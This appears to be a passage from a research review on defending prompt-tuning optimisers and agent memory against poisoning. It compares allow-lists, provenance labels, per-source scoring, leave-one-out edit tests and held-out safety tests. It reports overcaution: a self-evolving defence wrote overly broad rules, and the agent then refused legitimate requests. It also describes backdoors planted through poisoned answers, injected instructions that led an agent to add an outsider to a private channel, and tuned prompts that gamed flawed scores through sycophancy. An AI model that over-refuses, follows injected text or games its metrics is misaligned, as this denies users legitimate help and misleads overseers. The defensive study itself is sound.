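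The best measurements of these defences come from retrieval. Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their collection. When the false articles came from obscure publishers, this filter cut the share of forecasts they changed from 74% to 14%, about what chance alone produces. The filter did not make forecasts less accurate when there was no attack. But it checked only the publisher's name on each article, and when the same false articles carried the names of approved publishers, they changed 77% of forecasts.

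An allow-list is therefore only as reliable as the identity check behind it. In prompt tuning, a scoring service could cryptographically sign each score, which would expose changes made on the way to the optimiser. The signature would not help if the attacker controlled the service, because the service would sign the false scores too. A cap on queries per customer works only if accounts are hard to create. With 500 queries and a cap of five, an attacker with one account can supply at most 1% of the data, but an attacker with twenty accounts can supply up to 20%.

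The program may not be able to rely on the model to weigh its sources. Lu and Zhang gave identical false articles the names of major news agencies, obscure websites or common outlets, and the forecasts shifted by almost exactly the same amount each time. However, their models had only seven or eight billion parameters and no specific instruction about publishers. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store notes from websites and other tools and act on them in later sessions. One defence, an explicit rule that labelled such notes as untrusted and gave them less weight when the agent made plans, had a modest benefit.

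The table shows how often the attacker's false information affected the agent's behaviour, as a range across four combinations of models and software.

| Defence for agent memory | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 67–73% |
| General safety filter (Llama Guard) | 59–63% |
| Warning in the system prompt to distrust stored notes | 53–61% |
| Detector built for memory attacks | 51–57% |
| Provenance labels | 51–56% |
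| Finding and merging contradictory notes | 41–48% |

The labels hardly changed how often the agent retrieved a false note, so most of their effect came when the agent used the note. The warning worked at the same point and helped slightly less. Zang and colleagues didn't design their attacks to get around these defences, so an attacker who did might do better. Zang and colleagues also report no utility figures with these results, and the labels might well make an agent ignore useful notes too.

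These results are for agent memory, and a prompt optimiser may respond differently. Still, they suggest that developers should enforce rules about sources in code where possible, and treat labels in the text as a weaker addition.

Provenance also makes checking by hand more efficient, because a reviewer can concentrate on the less trusted contributors. Without it, the reviewer has to sample at random. In the main attack by Koh and colleagues, 120 of 400 reference answers were false, so a random sample of nine would have a 95% chance of including a false one. Five false answers out of 50 were also enough for a backdoor in one run, and there the reviewer would have to check 22 for the same chance. The reviewer must also recognise a false answer on sight or look it up, which could take much longer than drawing the sample.

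### Scoring sources separately

A program can limit the influence of any single source by judging each one alone and combining the results. Lu and Zhang had the model make one forecast per article, plus one with no article, and took the median. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0) over all questions, so lower is better. Without an attack, separate forecasts lowered the score from 0.250 to 0.222, apparently because these small models' forecasts become too optimistic when the prompt contains many articles together. Defences rarely improve accuracy as this one did, though the extra forecasts take more computation.

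With one false article per question, the attack changed 18% of forecasts, compared with 56% without the defence. With five, it still changed 52%, because there were only about seven forecasts to combine and most came from false articles, which therefore determined the median.

Filtering can bring that point closer. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters used stricter relevance rules and kept at most five articles. On average, 3.7 of those were false, compared with 4.1 of the ten kept by the looser forecaster. The attacker's articles were exactly on topic, so the strict filter removed mainly honest ones. A tuning program that keeps only the most informative queries could have the same problem.

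Prompts have no median, so the method needs some adapting. The optimiser could read one source at a time and propose edits, and the program could keep those that several sources support. How the items are grouped matters a great deal. If a tenth of the queries are poisoned and the program mixes them at random into groups of m, the share of groups with no poisoned query is

0.9ᵐ

If 10% of queries are poisoned, the chance that a random group contains no poisoned query is 53% for groups of six, 43% for groups of eight and 35% for groups of ten, so most groups of ten contain a poisoned query. PRA-RAG has a similar limit when it combines random sets of documents. With ten documents in sets of three, one false document leaves 84 of the 120 possible sets clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. Grouping queries by source avoids this problem, because one attacker's queries then stay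 together and affect only that attacker's groups.

SkillOpt already favours edits that recur across groups, although it does this to improve quality, not security. Koh and colleagues point out that a trigger in 30% of a batch easily meets this test, which may be one reason repeated false answers survived. Support from several groups is good evidence only if the groups come from different people.

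Unusual users lose the most utility. If only one branch of the library has a braille collection, a correct instruction about it will never have support from a second branch. The optimiser also has to make more calls, since each one covers less data.

### Warnings and defences that learn

A developer can add a warning to the optimiser's instructions, for instance that queries may contain false scores. Writing it takes a minute, but too strict a warning might make the optimiser ignore useful feedback. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) controls for this in agents with memory by using GEPA to tune a warning on a mixture of attacks and ordinary requests. The warning scored 1 for each attack it stopped and each ordinary request it let through, and 0 otherwise.

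With this scoring, if a share a of the examples are attacks, a warning that blocks everything scores a. With half attacks it scores 0.5, which leaves clear room for improvement. With 90% attacks it scores 0.9, so a useless warning looks excellent. The loop also gives the tuning model the text of successful attacks, so that model needs the same protection as any other prompt optimiser.

Noor and Jiang show that a defence that learns its own rules can make them too broad. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) monitors an agent, uses a judge to decide whether each episode was harmful, and writes security rules from the harmful ones. The agent receives these rules in later tasks. In the test, a hidden instruction led an agent in a simulated Slack workspace to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but the rule it wrote often covered adding or inviting people in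 general instead of only requests to do so that came from untrusted text.

Before this episode, a Nemotron model with SED completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone. Afterwards it completed 18 of 50. It still resisted the original attack in all 60 trials and completed every unrelated task, so neither ASR nor a utility test made up of unrelated tasks would have revealed the damage. Detecting it requires testing legitimate requests that closely resemble the attacks, such as a borrower at the library asking for her own loan record.

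The loss was smaller in another batch of ten runs under the same conditions, where the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests. Three other models ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But SED could also learn a restrictive rule without an attack, because its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

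The first of two attempted remedies gives the model that writes the rule a matching legitimate example along with the attack. The second checks a proposed rule before SED stores it. This check looks for an exception for requests from the user, tries the rule on eight generated legitimate requests, and can send the rule back up to twice to be narrowed.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
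|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the test for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

The original attack failed in all 60 trials in each of these conditions, so ASR can't be used to choose between them. If the developer requires a utility of at least 85%, only the test for broad rules qualifies, and only with Nemotron. With gpt-oss-120b, the other remedy has higher utility, but neither qualifies. Even when the rule was correctly narrow, an agent sometimes refused a legitimate request that looked like the attack.

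This matters for prompt tuning because a prompt optimiser also learns rules from what it reads. In the run with harmful queries and the helpfulness metric, it wrote a safety rule after one batch, and the ASR fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues did not test how the new prompt handled ordinary requests on sensitive subjects. An attacker who only wanted to make an assistant unhelpful might succeed with harmful queries alone, and the result would count as an improvement under ΔASR.

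### Testing each edit and each prompt

To counter the carrier effect, in which a useful edit gets a harmful one past the validation gate, Koh and colleagues suggest scoring the candidate again with one edit left out at a time. They have not tested this as a defence. If V is the validation score, the contribution of edit i is

gᵢ = V(all edits) − V(all edits except i)

and the program keeps the edit only if gᵢ exceeds some minimum. In the Skills that Koh and colleagues assembled by hand, this gives 0.2075 for the useful edit and 0.0050 for the backdoor, so almost any reasonable minimum would separate them.

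Computing this for every candidate would be expensive. One of their question-answering runs took about 6,800 model calls, with 40 steps and 100 validation questions per candidate. With about three edits per candidate, leaving each one out in turn adds up to

40 × 3 × 100 = 12,000 calls

and nearly triples the total. If the program does this only for candidates that have already passed the gate, and four of them pass, the extra cost is 1,200 calls, or about 18%.

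Edits can also pass by chance, since even an unchanged Skill passed the gate three times in ten. Requiring an edit to pass three independent evaluations would cut this to about 3% (0.3³), but a helpful edit that passes nine times in ten would then survive only 73% of the time (0.9³). Good instructions for rare situations would often be lost, since the validation data may contain no example of them. A low minimum contribution could also let a backdoor through, since the original wording of one learned rule contributed 0.02 on clean answers. If the validation answers are false too, the backdoor will appear to contribute a great deal.

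A held-out safety test ignores the training signal altogether. The developer keeps a fixed set of harmful requests out of the tuning data and compares the ASR of the new prompt with that of the old one. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each prompt needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. A rise from 0.07 to 0.30, as in the worst round of the main fake reward run, needs about 40. A rise from 0.07 to 0.15, the peak with highlighting, needs about 240. Testing two prompts on 300 requests each takes 600 answers, 4% of what Zhao and colleagues spent on testing all fifty rounds.

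This test seems to give the most protection for the effort of these defences, because it measures the harm however the attacker caused it. It misses harm that the requests don't elicit, such as a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain. It also misses over-refusal, unless the developer adds legitimate requests on the same subjects. The test loses its value if the program uses it to choose among many candidates, because the tuning then begins to fit the test.

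### Reading and cleaning the prompt

A large advantage of prompt tuning over training a model's weights is that a person can read the result. At 200 words a minute, each of the three backdoored Skills from Koh and colleagues' main question-answering test would take three to eight minutes to read, and comparing the text with the last approved version would take less time.

Researchers tested how much such reading can reveal by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, half the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following it. In another, the score rewarded agreeing with the strange beliefs of simulated users, but only those who trusted AI uncritically. In the third, a model had to criticise its own word puzzle for a judge, and admitting a fault could lower its score. A large majority of the tuned prompts that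 caused frequent exploitation described the trick openly. The same tricks were mentioned less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

A language model then deleted the instructions that exploited the scoring and kept the rest. In general, exploitation fell and the real quality of the answers rose, while the flawed score went down. A validation gate that uses the same flawed score will therefore reject the cleaned prompt, and further tuning will probably bring the exploit back. The developer has to approve the cleaned prompt on other grounds and repair the metric before tuning again.

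Cleaning sometimes left traces that still had an effect. In the task with trusting users, a leftover list of technical jargon was enough to make the model support their beliefs with pseudoscience. A prompt may also omit a trick that the target model already uses without being told. Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide anything, but an attacker might get the optimiser to write a harmful rule that reads like routine procedure. The reviewer should therefore rerun the safety and utility tests after every deletion.

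The table matches each defence to the faults it can address. Few of these defences have been tried in prompt tuning, so most of the matches are inferred from where a fault enters the loop.

| Defence | Most useful against | Little use against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score format and range | Score tampering with impossible values | Plausible false scores, fake rewards, poisoned reference answers | Almost none |
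| Independent metrics | Score tampering, deceived evaluators, badly chosen metrics | Fake rewards that mislead only the optimiser | A second evaluator, and time to settle disagreements |
| Alarm for a fall in score | Some fake rewards | Score tampering, backdoors from poisoned reference answers | Honest runs on trusted data |
| Provenance | Harmful queries, fake rewards and poisoned reference answers from a few sources | Forged identities, badly chosen metrics | Record-keeping, and some loss of privacy |
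| Scoring sources separately | The same faults, while most sources are honest | A majority of false sources, tampering with every score | More model calls, and the loss of rare but valid lessons |
| Validating each edit alone | Backdoors from poisoned training answers | Poisoned validation answers, score tampering | From about 18% more model calls to nearly three times as many |
| Held-out safety test | Any fault that makes the model fulfil more harmful requests | Backdoors with an unknown trigger, over-refusal | A few hundred answers per prompt |
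| Human review of the final prompt | Any fault that leaves a plain harmful instruction | Indirect wording, and flaws the target model already had | Minutes per prompt, and new tests after each deletion |
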